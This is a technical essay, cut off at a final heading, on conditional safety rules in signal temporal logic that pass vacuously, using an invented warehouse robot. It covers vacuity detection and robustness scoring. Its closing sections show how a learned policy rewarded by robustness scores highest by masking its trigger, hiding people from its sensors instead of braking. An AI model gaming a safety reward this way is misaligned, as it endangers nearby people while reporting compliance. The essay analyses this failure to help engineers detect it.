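# Conditional safety rules in signal temporal logic that pass because their trigger never fires

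## A conditional safety rule and the ways a robot can satisfy it

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what real-valued signals, such as distance and speed, must do over time. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), and much of the early work used it to check simulations of electronic circuits. Roboticists now use it to specify what a robot must and must not do, precisely enough for a computer to check a recorded run against the requirement. Some of the newest work applies STL to robots that learn their behaviour from data. *Logic-VLA* (2026) uses STL formulas to condition a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses STL to state the operational constraints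 on a robot that runs a large pretrained model.

Many safety rules for robots are conditional, such as "if a person is near, the robot's speed is low." A rule of this form holds whenever its "if" part is false, so a robot that never registers anyone as near cannot break it. This is usually appropriate, since a robot does not need to slow down in an empty aisle. But the "if" part depends on a sensor reading, so the rule also holds when the robot drives fast past someone its sensors missed.

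### Signals, traces and formulas

A signal assigns a real number to every moment in a time interval. A trace is a set of signals over the same interval, such as a robot's speed and distance readings over one minute. The robot's behavior in a trace comes from its policy, the learned function that chooses its next action from its observations. Some robots also have a shield, a component that checks each proposed action against a formal rule and replaces actions that would break it.

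Checking an STL formula against a trace, which is called monitoring, requires only the trace. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013) point out in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* that monitoring needs no model of the system and so works on a black box. This makes it well suited to neural networks. However, each verdict covers only one trace, so a robot that passes on one run may still fail on another.

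The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a comparison between a signal and a number. Donzé and colleagues write every predicate in the form x ≥ 0, so "the distance is at most 2 m" becomes "2 minus the distance is at least 0". Predicates combine through "not", "and" and "or", and two operators bring in time:

- always[a,b] φ: the formula φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds ahead.
- eventually[a,b] φ: the formula φ holds at one or more moments from a to b seconds ahead.

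Either operator can be defined using the other, because "always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ". Formally, both are defined using a third operator, "until", which the rules discussed here don't need. The operators can also be nested. An example in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, requires the absolute value of a signal x to stay below 6 at all times. Whenever a separate trigger signal rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

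The running example from here on is a warehouse robot that shares its aisles with human pickers. Its safety rule is:

**always[0,60] ( m ≤ 2 → v ≤ 0.3 )**

The formula requires that, at every moment of the next 60 seconds, if the measured distance m to the nearest person is at most 2 metres, then the speed v is at most 0.3 metres per second. The comparison m ≤ 2 is the trigger, or antecedent, and v ≤ 0.3 is the consequent. The formula does not use d, the true physical distance from the robot to the nearest person, because the robot has access to d only through its sensing.

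The warehouse example is invented, but rules of this form are in use. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give the rule that a robot navigating light and dark areas must move slowly whenever the uncertainty of its position estimate exceeds a threshold. As in the warehouse example, the trigger is a quantity inside the robot's own software.

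### What "if" means in the rule

In STL, "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", which philosophers call the material reading of the conditional. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) rewrites conditionals this way before analysing a formula. The warehouse robot's rule becomes "at every moment, either m is above 2 or v is at most 0.3".

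This reading makes sense because the rule forbids only one combination, near and fast. It permits near and slow, and it doesn't restrict the robot when nobody is near. The formula should therefore be false in the forbidden combination and true in every other, including whenever A is false. Replacing the arrow with "and" would be far worse, because "Always, m ≤ 2 and v ≤ 0.3" requires a person to be near the robot for the whole minute.

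Readers do not always take "if" this way. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) asked 104 people who work with software requirements what 12 conditional sentences imply when the "if" part does not occur. In 51% of the answers, respondents said the sentence left that case open, which agrees with the material reading. In 46.9%, they said the "then" part must not occur either, which turns "if" into "if and only if". The remaining 2.1% chose an option included to catch careless reading. Nearly all the respondents worked in Germany and read the sentences in a second language, so the exact split may differ elsewhere.

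Reading "if" more strictly, as "if and only if", does not suit a speed limit, because a robot parked in an empty aisle would break the rule by being slow with nobody near. It also would not help when the robot fails to detect a person. If m reads 8 m and the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, both halves of the conditional are false, so the rule passes under either reading. The problem with untriggered rules therefore does not come from how logicians use "if", and a more natural reading would not fix it.

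The material reading does catch people out, though, including people with training in logic. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked users who knew temporal logic to formalize the requirement that a vehicle's speed will, at some time in the first 30 seconds, go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them answered with:

eventually[0,30] ( speed > 100 → always[0,20] speed > 100 )

Every vehicle satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the conditional is true at that moment because its trigger is false, and "eventually" requires only one such moment. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the conditional is true at time zero because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. The user should have written "and" instead of the arrow.

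The warehouse rule has no such mistake. A robot can break it, and the formula expresses what its author meant. But how informative a given pass is depends on the trace.

### Robustness

A yes or no is often too coarse, so STL also has a numerical verdict. Robustness is a number saying by how much a trace satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). It is built up from the predicates, and the definitions in Donzé and colleagues come to this, with ρ for robustness at time t:

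| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | the value of x at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always[a,b] φ | the lowest value of ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the highest value of ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |

Strictly, the last two rows take an infimum and a supremum, which matters only for signals that approach an extreme value without reaching it. The table has no row for the conditional because "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B).

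Tumova and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that must always stay within range of a wifi router. Because the rule says "always", the score depends only on the moment when the robot is farthest from the router. If the router's range is 20 m, a robot that gets as far as 15 m away scores +5, and one that gets as far as 23 m away scores −3.

Donzé and colleagues prove two theorems about this number. The first is that a trace with positive robustness satisfies the formula and a trace with negative robustness violates it, while a robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive. The second is that if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness ρ, then any other trace whose signals differ from it by less than ρ at every moment also satisfies the formula. For a distance sensor, this guarantee covers every error smaller than ρ. It does not cover larger errors, and when a sensor misses a person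 altogether, the reading can be wrong by many metres.

### True proximity and measured proximity

Tumova and colleagues list imperfect perception first among the difficulties of using formal methods outside simulation. They note that maps are imprecise and that a robot may observe the true state only in part and with noise. For a rule with a distance in its trigger, the difficulty is that m and d may fall on different sides of 2 metres. Each can be on either side, so there are four possibilities at any moment.

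| | m ≤ 2 m (trigger true) | m > 2 m (trigger false) |
|---|---|---|
| **d ≤ 2 m (a person is near)** | Detected person. The rule limits speed to 0.3 m/s. | Missed person. The rule sets no limit. |
| **d > 2 m (nobody is near)** | False alarm. The rule limits speed, though nobody needs it. | Clear floor. The rule sets no limit, and nobody needs one. |

The warehouse needs the same rule with d in place of m. The two versions agree when a person is present and detected, and when the floor is clear and nothing is detected. In a false alarm, the measured rule is stricter than necessary, which wastes time. When a person is present but not detected, the measured rule permits any speed.

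Three short traces show how the robot can satisfy the rule. In each, the robot's software reports 8 m, the limit of its range, when it finds no one.

*A person is near and the robot slows.* A picker stands one metre to the side of the robot's path. The robot approaches at 1.5 m/s and brakes to 0.25 m/s by the time the distance falls to 2 m, at 20 seconds. It takes about 14 seconds to creep past, then speeds up again once the measured distance m is back above 2. The measured distance matches the true one wherever it matters. The rule holds during those 14 seconds because the robot is slow, and during the other 46 because the trigger is false. Even in this run, where the robot slows as intended, the rule requires nothing most of the time.

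*No person is near.* The robot drives down the empty aisle at a steady 1.5 m/s, and m stays at 8 m for the full minute. The trigger is never true, so the rule holds throughout.

*A person is near and m reads 8 m.* The picker is back, one metre from the robot's path, but the end of a shelf hides her from the sensor. The robot drives down the aisle at a steady 1.5 m/s, and m stays at 8 m for the full minute. The rule holds throughout, even though the picker is within 2 metres of the robot for a little over two seconds while it moves at five times the permitted speed.

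The empty aisle and the hidden picker produce the same trace, so no calculation that uses only m and v can tell them apart, whether it returns a yes-or-no verdict or a robustness value. Distinguishing them requires an independent source for d, such as an overhead camera or a simulator's record of where everybody stood.

### Avoiding the trigger and masking it

The floor around a robot may be clear by luck or because of the robot's policy. A robot that takes the next aisle whenever it detects a picker ahead keeps d above 2 m. This is avoiding the trigger, which means keeping it false by having no person actually within the stated distance. As far as this rule goes, this is excellent behavior, and arguably better than passing people at 0.3 m/s.

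A robot masks the trigger when its behaviour keeps the trigger false in the measured signals while it is true in the world. For example, the robot might cut corners so tightly that shelving hides anyone standing behind it, or travel with its only camera facing away from the side where people work. Masking need not be intentional. A policy can learn to cut corners because the route is shorter, but the danger to a person behind the shelving is the same.

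Both are possible because the robot's own behavior helps determine whether the trigger fires. The standard example of an untriggered rule is simpler in this respect. In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues consider a system that must answer each request with a grant within 2 time units, and note that a trace without requests satisfies the rule vacuously. The engineer supplies the requests, so a test without any is the engineer's oversight. Ferrère and colleagues criticize ordinary STL for not distinguishing a system's inputs from its outputs. That distinction would be hard to apply to the warehouse robot anyway, because d depends on both an input, where the pickers walk, and an output, the robot's own path. The value of m depends on these and also on where the sensor points.

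The light-and-dark robot can satisfy its rule in the same two ways. It can slow down when its position estimate is poor, or it can stay in well-lit areas, where the estimate is good and the speed limit does not apply. An estimator that understated its uncertainty would also keep the limit from applying, but the position estimate would be no more accurate.

### Did the rule do any work, and was anyone in danger?

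The table separates two questions that a pass alone does not distinguish: whether the rule's trigger fired, and whether anyone was in danger, which here means within 2 metres of a robot moving faster than 0.3 m/s. The measured signals are enough to answer the first, but the second requires the true distance.

Logicians say a rule is vacuously satisfied when it holds although some part of it made no difference. The most common form is antecedent failure, in which the trigger is false at every moment the rule covers. Dokhanchi and colleagues do not consider such a trace a useful test, and they detect it by checking the trace against an altered formula. They are right about testing, because a minute in an empty aisle is no evidence that the robot would slow down for anybody. But a vacuous pass does not mean that anything went wrong. The robot passes vacuously when the aisle is empty, when it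 takes a detour round the picker and when the picker is hidden, and only the last case puts a person at risk.

A rule can also hold vacuously when people are nearby. A robot that never exceeds 0.2 m/s always satisfies the consequent, so it passes whether or not the trigger fires. Even if its sensors missed every picker in the building, it would still satisfy the rule evaluated with the true value of d. The warehouse may find such a robot useless, but pickers are safer around it than around many robots that satisfy the rule non-vacuously.

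A working trigger doesn't settle the second question either. Suppose the robot meets two pickers in the same minute. At 10 seconds it detects the first and brakes to 0.25 m/s before passing him. At 45 seconds it passes the second at 1.5 m/s, because a stack of pallets hides her and m reads 8 m. This puts her in exactly the danger the rule is meant to prevent, but the rule still holds for all 60 seconds because the robot responded correctly when the trigger fired. A check for antecedent failure also finds no problem, since the trigger was true for about 14 of those seconds.

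## Detecting that a rule was never triggered

Chip designers ran into this problem before roboticists did. They use model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a mathematical model of a design and either proves that the design meets a requirement or finds a run that breaks it. A typical requirement is that a grant eventually follows every request. If a mistake in the model prevents any requests from arriving, the program reports that the requirement holds, even though no run tested whether a grant follows a request.

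### From antecedent failure to vacuity

The term antecedent failure comes from Beatty and Bryant. Their 1994 paper on the formal verification of a microprocessor was the first to describe the problem, as Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) note in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*.

Three years later Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that in their experience "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" when engineers first run formal verification on a new hardware design. They added that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's environment. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, largely credit this report for the research that followed. The 20% figure is one laboratory's summary of its own work, and it concerns first runs, when mistakes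 in the models are most likely.

The IBM group also gave the first formal definition of vacuity. A part of a formula does not affect the result if the model still satisfies the formula when that part is replaced by any other formula. A model satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula has at least one such part. For example, a model without requests vacuously satisfies "if there is a request, a grant eventually follows", because it would still satisfy the rule if "a grant eventually follows" were replaced by anything else.

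Beer and colleagues had an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (2002), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, strengthened the definition of vacuity by checking whether every part of the formula affects the result, and covered more expressive logics. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, pointed out that Kupferman and Vardi had not addressed whether this closer check was practical or useful, which engineers' experience later made a serious question.

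### The mutation test

Applying the definition literally would take infinitely many checks, one for each formula that could replace the part, but using the part's polarity reduces them to one. A part has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations, including zero, and negative polarity if it is under an odd number. Making a positive part true less often can only make the whole formula harder to satisfy, so the hardest replacement for it is the constant "false". The reverse holds for a negative part, so its hardest replacement is "true". If a trace satisfies the formula after the hardest replacement, it also satisfies it after any other replacement.

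Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, go through the test for requests and acknowledgements. For the warehouse robot's rule it runs like this:

1. Rewrite the arrow. The rule becomes always[0,60] ( not (m ≤ 2) or v ≤ 0.3 ).
2. Count the negations over each part. The consequent v ≤ 0.3 has none, so it is positive. The trigger m ≤ 2 has one, so it is negative.
3. Replace the consequent with "false". Since "not near, or false" means the same as "not near", this leaves always[0,60] ( m > 2 ).
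4. Go back to the original rule and replace the trigger with "true". Since "not true, or slow" means the same as "slow", this leaves always[0,60] ( v ≤ 0.3 ).
5. Check the trace against both altered formulas, the mutations. If it satisfies either one, it satisfied the rule vacuously.

The following table shows the test results for the traces from the previous section, plus one in which a robot moves slowly past a picker it has detected. All five traces satisfy the original rule.

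| Trace | always ( m > 2 ) | always ( v ≤ 0.3 ) | Verdict | Was anyone in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot brakes for a detected picker | fails | fails | not vacuous | no |
| Robot drives at 1.5 m/s in an empty aisle | holds | fails | vacuous | no |
| Robot drives at 1.5 m/s past a hidden picker | holds | fails | vacuous | yes |
| Robot crawls at 0.2 m/s past a detected picker | fails | holds | vacuous | no |
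| Robot brakes for one picker and speeds past a hidden one | fails | fails | not vacuous | yes |

A trace that satisfies the rule avoids both flags only if m falls to 2 metres at some moment and v exceeds 0.3 m/s at another. The crawling robot comes near somebody, so its trigger fires, but the test still flags it because the robot was slow anyway and the trigger made no difference.

When always ( m > 2 ) holds, the run contains no evidence about braking, and the engineer needs a run in which a person is detected. When always ( v ≤ 0.3 ) holds, the robot was slow for the whole run, so that flag is no cause for alarm, even if the sensors missed someone.

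Polarity gives a single hardest replacement only if every occurrence of a part has the same polarity. Consider the rule that a robot which has stopped must stay stopped for five seconds:

always ( stopped → always[0,5] stopped )

The first "stopped" has negative polarity and the second has positive polarity. An engineer can test each occurrence separately, but replacing both with the same constant is useless because the rule becomes "if true then true" or "if false then false", which every trace satisfies. Ball and Kupferman instead put a free signal x in both places and require the formula to hold however x changes over time. No trace can meet that requirement here, because x may be true now and false a second later, so the test correctly shows that the rule depends on stopping.

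The IBM group's definition has another weakness when a rule repeats a part, which Armoni and colleagues found in 2003 and Gurfinkel and Chechik took up. Adding an irrelevant signal to a model can change a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. In a model where nothing ever changes, every formula that is true now stays true, so no formula put in place of "stopped" could break the rule. If the model also contains a blinking lamp, substituting "the lamp is on" breaks the rule, although the robot behaves as before. A free signal avoids the problem because it can change even if nothing in the model does. The warehouse rule mentions m and v only once each, so it doesn't need a free signal.

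### Vacuity in the formula, the system and the tests

Some formulas fail the mutation test before any robot behavior is checked. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines a specification as inherently vacuous if a mutation turns it into a simpler specification with the same meaning, so any system that satisfies it does so vacuously.

Dokhanchi and colleagues looked for this among 87 formulas from a study in which 30 people translated plain-English requirements for a car with a graphical tool. Five formulas were either impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, nine more had a redundant condition, and another five had a part that did no work. One of those five was:

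eventually[0,40] ( ( speed > 80 → eventually[0,20] rpm > 4000 ) and always[0,30] speed > 100 )

The last part already requires a speed above 100, so the trigger "speed > 80" must be true and the "if" has no effect. A program can detect this only if it is given the fact that any speed above 100 is also above 80. Dokhanchi and colleagues encode that fact by splitting the overlapping ranges into "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100" before the check begins. Analyzing this one formula still took about 11 hours, because the program had to establish that no possible signal satisfies either the formula or its mutation but not the other. The warehouse rule is not inherently vacuous, since the run with the detected picker satisfies the rule but neither mutation.

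A sound rule can also become vacuous because of other rules. In an example from Post and colleagues, a car's assistance function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds once someone has pressed a button for more than 5 seconds. Another requirement forbids pressing the button for more than 3 seconds. A car can satisfy both only if the first is never triggered. Post and colleagues checked more than 200 requirements from ten components of automotive projects at Bosch. Eight components had no vacuity, one had a vacuous requirement, and one was too large for their program to check.

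Treating a vacuous requirement as a likely error assumes that engineers only specify behaviour they expect to see, which is often untrue of safety rules. A warehouse might require the distance m to stay above 2.5 metres at all times and keep the speed limit in case the robot fails to maintain that distance. The distance requirement makes the speed limit vacuous, but the warehouse would still be right to keep it.

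Most vacuity, however, depends on the system's behavior and on how much of it the tests cover. Ball and Kupferman distinguish strong vacuity, a property of the system, from weak vacuity, a property of the test suite.

A specification is strongly vacuous when some part of it makes no difference in any run the system can produce. Suppose a programmer mistakenly records m in millimetres instead of metres. A person one metre away then reads as 1000, and no test will make m ≤ 2 true unless someone touches the sensor. The rule will therefore pass until someone fixes the mistake.

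A test suite is weakly vacuous when some part of the rule made no difference in any run. A hundred runs in an empty building at night are weakly vacuous even if the robot brakes perfectly by day. The engineer can't tell from this result alone whether the system has a fault like the millimetre mistake or the suite needs more tests.

A large suite can easily avoid weak vacuity because the definition covers the suite as a whole. One run in which the robot brakes for a picker is enough, even among 10,000 runs in empty aisles. Two runs that are each vacuous can also avoid it together. If the robot crawls past a detected picker in one run and speeds down an empty aisle in another, each run fails the mutation that the other satisfies, so the suite is not vacuous. A count of vacuous runs is therefore more informative than a single verdict on the suite.

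Ball and Kupferman use a small circuit to show what weak vacuity can add to ordinary test coverage. The circuit must acknowledge each request immediately or within the next two steps. Three test sequences pass and together exercise every transition of the circuit, which would normally count as thorough testing. To check the requirement, the tester runs the circuit alongside a monitor, a small state machine that tracks whether a request is still waiting. The tests never exercise the monitor's transition for an acknowledgement that arrives two steps after a request, with no new request at the same moment.

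The circuit cannot produce that event. It acknowledges a request either immediately or when another request arrives, so a request can go unacknowledged forever if no other follows. The tests missed the bug because they always sent another request in time. If the monitor has only one possible move at each step, finding the unused transition takes almost no extra computation, since the tester can mark each transition as the monitor uses it and see which ones remain unmarked.

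Strong and weak vacuity differ in how hard they are to check. For linear temporal logic, a relative of STL without real-valued signals or time bounds in seconds, the known algorithms detect strong vacuity using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (the class PSPACE), which is no harder than model checking itself. Weak vacuity is easier to detect if the engineer tests one occurrence at a time, because the computer only has to evaluate each mutation on each run, which takes polynomial time (the class PTIME). Testing all occurrences of a part together raises the bound to PSPACE again. For specifications written as monitors, Ball and Kupferman prove that the problem is complete for NLOGSPACE, a class of problems that need very little memory.

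Those results for strong vacuity assume a finite model, but a robot moves through continuous space. Such systems are usually modelled as hybrid automata, and Dokhanchi and colleagues note that the verification problem for hybrid automata is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Engineers can sometimes prove that a particular robot's rule is strongly vacuous, as with the millimetre mistake, but for most robots they have to work from recorded runs.

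### Checking recorded signals

Dokhanchi and colleagues adapted the test to STL and applied it to one trace at a time. For each trigger in a formula, they built an antecedent failure mutation, which requires the trigger to stay false throughout what they call its effective interval, the time during which it could affect the verdict.

The calculation starts at the top of the formula with the interval [0,0], because the verdict on the whole formula concerns time zero. Each "always" or "eventually" on the way down to the trigger adds its own bounds, while "and", "or", "not" and the arrow add nothing. Dokhanchi and colleagues work through a formula with one conditional inside another:

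always[1,2] ( eventually[3,5] b → always[4,6] ( c → eventually[0,2] d ) )

The outer trigger, eventually[3,5] b, lies under always[1,2], so its effective interval is [0,0] + [1,2] = [1,2]. The inner trigger, c, also lies under always[4,6], so its effective interval is [1,2] + [4,6] = [5,8]. The two mutations are always[1,2] ( not eventually[3,5] b ) and always[5,8] ( not c ). If c occurs only at 9 seconds, it falls outside [5,8], so the second mutation holds and correctly flags the trace.

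The interval can be too wide for nested conditionals. Suppose b occurs only at 4 seconds. The outer trigger is then true at 1 second and false for the rest of its interval, so the inner conditional applies only between 5 and 7 seconds. If c occurs only at 7.5 seconds, it triggers nothing, but it still falls inside [5,8], and neither mutation flags the trace.

The warehouse rule has only one conditional. The effective interval of its trigger is [0,60], so the mutation is always[0,60] ( not (m ≤ 2) ), the same formula that resulted from replacing the consequent with "false". The rule falls outside the class for which Dokhanchi and colleagues define the mutation. They require the consequent to begin with a temporal operator, such as "eventually within 10 seconds", because a system needs time to respond to a request. The warehouse rule is stricter, since the robot must already be slow when m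 reaches 2 metres. The mutation still works unchanged because it does not contain the consequent.

To see how often vacuous traces occur in practice, Dokhanchi and colleagues tested a simulated automatic transmission. They used S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox that searches for inputs that make a system break its requirements. Each run lasted 30 simulated seconds and recorded the gear, engine speed and vehicle speed.

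| Requirement | Vacuous runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| No shift from second gear to first and back to second in less than 2.5 s | 1,989 of 2,000 | 11 |
| After a shift into first gear, no shift out of it within 2.5 s | 1,994 of 2,000 | 6 |
| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500 rpm, vehicle speed does not exceed 85 in the first 10 s | 97 of 307 | 210 |
| Within 10 s vehicle speed reaches 80, and from then on engine speed stays at or below 4,500 rpm | 1,996 of 2,000 | 4 |

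For three of the four requirements, more than 99% of the runs were vacuous. The first requirement went through 2,000 simulations, but the transmission made the relevant gear change in only 11 of them, so the total could give an engineer too much confidence in the result. The search was designed to find violations, which did not help it reach the trigger, so later methods direct the search at the trigger itself. The third requirement had far fewer vacuous runs, probably because its trigger is a limit on engine speed that ordinary driving can stay within, whereas the first two are triggered by a particular gear change.

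The fourth requirement has a further problem, which its four remaining runs hide. Its formula is:

eventually[0,10] ( v ≥ 80 → always[0,30] engine speed ≤ 4500 )

This formula uses an arrow where the English says "and", the same mistake as in the previous section, so any run that begins below 80 satisfies it at time zero. The car reached 80 in four runs. If those runs began below 80, they could not have broken the rule either, even though its trigger fired.

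Ball and Kupferman's more general test would catch this. Replacing the consequent with "false" leaves eventually[0,10] ( v < 80 ), which every run that begins below 80 satisfies. For a single "always" over a conditional, as in the warehouse rule, this replacement produces the same formula as the antecedent failure mutation. Under "eventually" the two formulas differ, and a check for antecedent failure alone can miss a wrongly written rule.

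The check runs in time proportional to the number of arrows, the size of the formula and the length of the signal, so it is fast enough for anyone who already monitors an STL rule to run on every trace, including traces from a learned policy.

### Which vacuous passes matter

As the tools improved, engineers began to receive warnings they did not care about. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* (2015) that verification engineers do not regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem. Some definitions also require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results that do not interest her. *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007), an earlier conference paper, had already raised both objections. Ben-David and Kupferman respond to the same complaint in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* by looking for a way to rank the warnings by importance. Shoham Ben-David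 worked on all three papers and was also one of the four IBM researchers who had reported that vacuous passes always point to a real problem.

The test can produce unwanted warnings for the warehouse rule. If the warehouse buys a robot that never exceeds 0.2 m/s, the mutation always ( v ≤ 0.3 ) holds on every run, so the test flags every run. The flag is correct under the definition, but the warehouse staff already know the robot is slow.

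Ben-David and colleagues propose reporting only temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a rule might require the robot to sound a tone after a person has come within 2 metres and then stayed there for three seconds. If people come near but nobody stays that long, the tone is never due and the rule goes untested. The program can detect this from the automaton that the model checker builds for the original property, so the check adds negligible time. It also shows the engineer why the pass was vacuous. Ben-David and colleagues report that, in their experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

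The warehouse rule has a single trigger and no sequence of conditions, so temporal antecedent failure is the same as ordinary antecedent failure for this rule. The narrower definition would save engineers time here too, because the crawling robot no longer sets off a warning when it passes a detected picker, while the millimetre mistake still does.

The claim that antecedent failure always indicates a problem is harder to carry over, because it comes from model checking, which covers every run of the model. If a robot spends one minute in an empty aisle, that trace shows antecedent failure and needs no explanation. Even antecedent failure in every possible run is weaker evidence of a problem for a robot than for a chip. A chip depends on its environment for requests, and the STL literature uses "vacuity" for a pass without any input, but the warehouse robot's own path helps determine whether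 its trigger fires. m never falls to 2 metres in any run if the robot's policy always avoids the trigger, which is fine, but it may also never do so if the policy masks the trigger. Temporal antecedent failure gives the same warning in both cases.

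## How the numerical score of a conditional favours an untriggered rule

A robot that brakes for a picker and one that speeds past a picker it failed to detect both pass the rule. Their robustness scores differ, but the robot that failed to detect the picker gets the higher one. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to increase that reward. An engineer who already has a rule in STL can use its robustness as the reward instead of inventing one. Li, Vasile and Belta took this approach with a closely related logic in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting a faulty reward function in ways its designer did not intend.

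### The score of the warehouse rule

A conditional scores the larger of its negated trigger and its consequent. For the warehouse rule these are m − 2 and 0.3 − v, so at any one instant the rule scores:

**max( m − 2, 0.3 − v )**

Four instants show how the two halves compare:

| Situation | m − 2 | 0.3 − v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest person at 5 m, robot at 1.5 m/s | 3 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Detected person at 1.5 m, robot at 0.1 m/s | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
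| Detected person at 1 m, robot stopped | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Missed person at 1 m, m reads 8 m, robot at 1.5 m/s | 6 | −1.2 | 6 |

A robot can't go slower than a full stop, so the speed half of the score never exceeds 0.3. The distance half can reach 6, at the limit of the sensor's range. In the last row, speed doesn't affect the score, and the robot would still get 6 at 3 m/s.

"Always" takes the minimum over the 60 seconds, so a run in which m falls to 2 metres at any moment scores at most 0.3, however carefully the robot drives. A run that keeps m above 2.3 metres throughout scores more than 0.3 at any speed, and therefore scores higher than every run in which the trigger fires. The robot that brakes to 0.25 m/s for a detected picker scores at most 0.05, while the robot that passes the hidden picker at 1.5 m/s scores 6.

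### What an optimiser gains by raising m

Suppose that early in training the robot passes 1.5 metres from a detected picker at 1.5 m/s. It breaks the rule and scores max(−0.5, −1.2), which is −0.5. If it slows to 1 m/s, the score is max(−0.5, −0.7), still −0.5. The score improves only when the speed drops below 0.8 m/s, but moving just 10 centimetres further away raises it to −0.4. A learning algorithm that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score will therefore learn to move away before it learns to brake. Once m is above 2 metres and the robot is moving fast, each extra metre adds 1 to the score, while slowing down slightly adds nothing.

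If the extra distance is real, this incentive is good, or at worst overcautious, since the rule requires no more than 2 metres. But the formula uses m, not d. When the sensor loses a picker who is one metre away, m jumps from 1 to 8 and the score rises to 6, although she is no farther away. A metre of sensor error therefore rewards the optimiser as much as a metre of real distance.

### Rescaling the two halves

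One could object that the formula compares metres with metres per second, so the 6 and the 0.3 reflect only the choice of units. Units did affect the result when Ferrère and colleagues searched for an input that would make a simulated car engine break a rule about its air-to-fuel ratio after a sudden press of the accelerator. The search found one when the pedal angle was in degrees. When they changed the unit to full revolutions, which doesn't change the rule's meaning, the score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts. When Li and colleagues trained a robot arm to put bread in a toaster, they avoided this kind of problem by putting the gripper's margins on the same scale as the others.

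For the warehouse rule, the engineer can divide each margin by its largest possible value, 6 m for distance and 0.3 m/s for speed. The score becomes max( (m − 2)/6, (0.3 − v)/0.3 ). A full stop beside a person now scores 1, and so does a distance reading of 8 m. Passing a picker at 0.25 m/s scores about 0.17, the same as keeping 3 m away.

This puts the best possible scores level, but the robot also has a job to do, and stopping costs it working time. Suppose it earns a task reward equal to the distance it covers in the minute divided by 90 metres, the most it can cover at 1.5 m/s. The robot that slows for the picker covers about 72 metres. Adding the task reward to the safety reward gives these totals, with the braking robot's safety score at its upper limit:

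| Run | Task reward alone | Plus original score | Plus rescaled score | Plus 1 for any pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a detected picker, then drives on | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| Stands beside a detected picker for the whole minute | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives at 1.5 m/s past a hidden picker | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling cuts the hidden-picker run's lead over the braking run from 6.15 to 1.03, but the hidden-picker run still scores highest. As a side effect, standing still now scores slightly higher than passing the picker correctly.

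A larger divisor doesn't solve the problem either. If the engineer divides the distance margin by 600 m instead of 6 m, a reading of 8 m scores only 0.01. But a robot that drives fast down an empty aisle then also scores 0.01, while one that stops there scores 1, so the safety reward favours standing still when nobody is near. No scale can lower the reward when a picker is hidden without also lowering it when the aisle is empty, because the two traces are identical.

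Some detectors report only whether a person is present, with no distance. Ferrère and colleagues studied an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell in which a yes-or-no condition triggered one of the requirements. The robustness was 0.5 for every pass and −0.5 for every failure, so it did not indicate how well the controller had responded. If the warehouse robot used such a trigger with the original speed margin, an untriggered run would score 0.5, still higher than the 0.3 for a full stop.

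### Rewarding only the pass

The last column of the table shows a different design, which gives a fixed reward when the rule holds and none when it fails. The reward is the same for every kind of pass. The hidden-picker run still scores higher, but only by 0.2, all of it from the task reward. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves that when rewards depend only on whether the rule passes, a policy can be optimal both for a rule and for a weakened version of it, so the reward may not encourage the policy to exercise the part that was weakened.

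The numerical score itself favours a larger m. Even with no task to complete, a policy trained on the original score earns a higher reward by raising m from 3 to 8, whereas a pass-only reward stays the same. Engineers accept this because pass-only rewards are hard to learn from. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) point out in *TGPO* that a reward based on satisfying the formula is extremely sparse on long tasks. If a policy fails every time, such a reward doesn't show which failure came closest to passing.

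### Separating inputs from outputs

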